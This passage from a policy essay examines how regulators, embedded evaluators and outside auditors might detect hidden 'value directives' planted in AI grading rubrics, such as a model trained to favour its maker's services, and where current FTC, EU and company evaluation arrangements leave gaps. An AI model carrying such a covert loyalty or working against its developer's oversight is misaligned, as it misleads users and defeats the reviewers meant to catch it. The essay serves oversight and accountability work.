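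The proposal concerns what companies train their models to do, so it covers the purpose of a grading rubric, but it wouldn't require anyone to hand one over. BCLP calls a policy statement the FTC's least binding tool and contrasts it with subpoenas and civil investigative demands, which the FTC can use to obtain information from companies. The FTC would be more likely to obtain a grader prompt through these, and it doesn't need the policy statement to use them.

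The FTC would have good reason to ask for grader prompts. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* points out that the agency has no test to separate an honest mistake from deliberate steering. A model's answers can't settle that question, as the GPT-4o episode illustrates. A criterion that names a party, with a record of who added it and why, would be much better evidence.

The FTC's two sitting commissioners voted to publish the proposed statement, and comments closed on 31 July 2026. According to PYMNTS, the FTC had not finalised the statement by September or said when it might. It does not appear to have adopted it since.

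### Europe's code and Illinois's audits

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 7.1 of its safety chapter, as Chan describes it, developers submit their model specs to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act for general-purpose AI models. The AI Office therefore gets the spec but not the rubric, and a reviewer needs both to match grading criteria to the spec's clauses.

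Chan thinks that developers may also have to document how well a model follows the parts of its spec that bear on systemic risks. Harmful manipulation is one of those risks, so a rule against manipulating users would probably qualify. The developer would then describe its tests, safeguards and serious incidents to the AI Office. Chan says a rule about following the law falls outside this duty, and a rule about recommending products fairly probably would too. The cloud company could sign the code and submit an accurate spec without mentioning the line about its services.

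Illinois has chosen audits, but the first are not due until 2028. How much they help detect hidden value directives will depend on whether auditors decide they need to inspect a developer's reward criteria.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo, one of the evaluators, tests models for signs that they deceive their developers. It had earlier argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version of a model misses problems that arise earlier in development, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo was writing about models that escape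 control, but its argument also applies to rubric edits, which happen early and leave their clearest trace in the company's records.

Employee-like access should include grader prompts if ordinary researchers at the company can read them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't make all the relevant information public because some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Sharing that information with evaluators who publish their conclusions is a compromise that would suit rubrics well.

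OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, depending on the assessment. Grader prompts could be in the source code or stored with the training data, but OpenAI's list doesn't mention them.

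The four have different jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the terms:

- METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can sample the model's answers during training, along with checkpoints and monitoring records.
- Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer, and will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations and internal use.
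- Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The fourth, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training, according to ITPro.

METR's sample of training answers could reveal a directive even without the rubric. If the cloud company gave an evaluator the same material, the evaluator might notice that the model named the company's storage service more often as training went on. The AI agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment noticed planted preferences in a similar way. The evaluator could then ask for the criteria used to score those answers.

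Apollo's report on incentives is the work most likely to involve reward criteria. One of the claims Apollo will test is that training did not incentivise subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions. A slanted rubric that the developer's leaders approved would not incentivise subversion, since the model would be doing what they wanted. Apollo could therefore correctly find the claim true of a model trained to promote its maker.

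Reviewers may also lack the time to read every rubric. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 3,800 working hours. Reading the rubrics in Scale AI's medical dataset alone, at a minute per line, would take between 2,300 and 6,700 hours, so a team of that size would have to sample the rubrics or search them for names.

Critics object mainly to the limits on access. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information for reasons including security and protecting intellectual property. A developer could easily cite either reason to withhold a rubric. METR has said that outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that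 its arrangement with METR is narrower than METR had proposed.

Apollo's evaluators also can't talk freely with OpenAI staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. These limits leave a serious gap in detecting value directives. If a director asks an engineer for a slanted line in the grading criteria, that engineer may be the only person willing to mention it, and the only record of the request might be a message.

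Even if the engineer spoke to Apollo, Apollo could not publish the account unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo verified it independently. An edit history or a fingerprint in the score log would be enough for Apollo to verify it. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions.

OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but considers them well short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

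### Evidence that a developer follows its spec

Chan, at GovAI, proposes that developers publish two kinds of evidence. The proposal covers every behaviour in a spec and would require less of developers than opening their files. Behavioural evidence shows what the model does: test results for each behaviour in the spec, measurements after release, and a public list of serious violations. Process evidence describes how the company makes the model follow the spec, including which employee is responsible and how the spec shapes the training data.

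For the cloud company, behavioural evidence might be the share of storage answers that recommend its own service, compared with the same share for a rival's model. Process evidence might be a description of who can change a rubric and who must approve the change. Chan doesn't ask developers to publish their grader prompts, but he suggests they describe how they audit training data for secret loyalties. A company could include its rubrics in that audit.

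The main reason for caution, according to Chan, is that a published spec is unlikely to disclose an objectionable behaviour, so a model can follow every clause and still have a secret loyalty, for example. Behavioural evidence has the same problem because the tests come from the spec. Process evidence is more useful, since an employee or an embedded evaluator can compare the described process with the real one. Chan regards an unexplained mismatch as possible evidence that the developer isn't trying hard enough.

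Publishing scores could also make specs worse. Chan warns that developers under pressure to show good results might write vaguer rules or leave out difficult ones. Vaguer rules would weaken rubric review as well.

Some processes are too commercially sensitive to publish in full, and Chan expects that a government customer could receive a less redacted version than the public would. Officials might then see more of how a model was trained than anyone else outside the company.

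### When the reviewer has a political interest

An official who dislikes a model's answers could influence the model much more precisely with access to the rubric, by asking for a particular line to be deleted instead of complaining that the answers lean one way.

In *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation argues that evaluation is "dual-use", because the access that lets a government check a model for hidden loyalties also lets it shape the model's behaviour. Federal agencies buy from AI companies, license exports of the chips they depend on and enforce antitrust law against them. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each. A company in that position may adjust its model to suit the administration without being asked.

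The think tank accepts that an administration should review the models it uses, and expects it to be good at catching some directives. Officials have strong reason to look for a model that favours its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for one that favours the administration. Similarly, OMB's guidance lets agencies ask vendors about changes made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government, but lists no question about changes made to please a US administration.

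Much of the opposition to the FTC's proposal comes from the same worry. The digital rights group EFF (2026), with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. The three groups also warn that vague standards would make it easier for officials to pressure developers informally. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, says the FTC would "police and then dictate" ideological truth. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) urges the FTC to be restrained about its own authority, though it agrees that some state laws raise free speech problems.

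The FTC argues that states are the ones distorting models. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes the agency's example of a company that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts, perhaps to comply with Colorado's AI law. This is a real kind of value directive, but the example comes from one side of politics, as did xAI's instruction to look for "woke ideology". An agency that searched rubrics only for examples like this one would miss directives with the opposite slant.

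These critics object to government judging what models say. None of them was writing about rubric review, but their argument applies to it if a single agency both reads the criteria and decides which ones are slanted.

One reply is to show the criteria to several reviewers who don't answer to the same people. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of keeping quiet about a directive that the government likes. The chance that three reviewers all keep quiet, if they decide independently, is

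0.2³ = 0.008

or less than 1%. The figures are invented, and independence is the weak point. Three firms that all hope for federal contracts could give way together, and the chance would then be much nearer 20%. The reviewers would also need to see the same material. OpenAI's four evaluators mostly examine different things under different terms, so one would often be unable to check another's silence.

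The Foundation for American Innovation comes closest to making this reply. It wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress. The evaluator would publish its results where possible. The foundation also urges independent researchers and non-profits to start auditing commercial models now, so that any later decision to shut them out would be easy to notice. An evaluator that answers to Congress could face pressure from whichever party controls Congress, which is one reason to have outside auditors too.

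Adding reviewers helps most when a government makes an explicit request. If an official asked the cloud company to drop a criterion about presenting both sides of a tax dispute, the edit history should show the deletion, and a second reviewer could ask for the reason. When a company acts on its own guess about what officials want, there is no request to find, and the engineer may give only "balance" as the written reason. A reviewer could still score matched answers under the old and new criteria to see which side gained.

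According to the Foundation for American Innovation, companies have their own reason to cooperate with outside evaluation, because a developer that already submits to it can truthfully tell an official that it couldn't insert a hidden loyalty undetected. For a loyalty inserted through a grading rubric, that would be true only if the evaluators could see the rubric.
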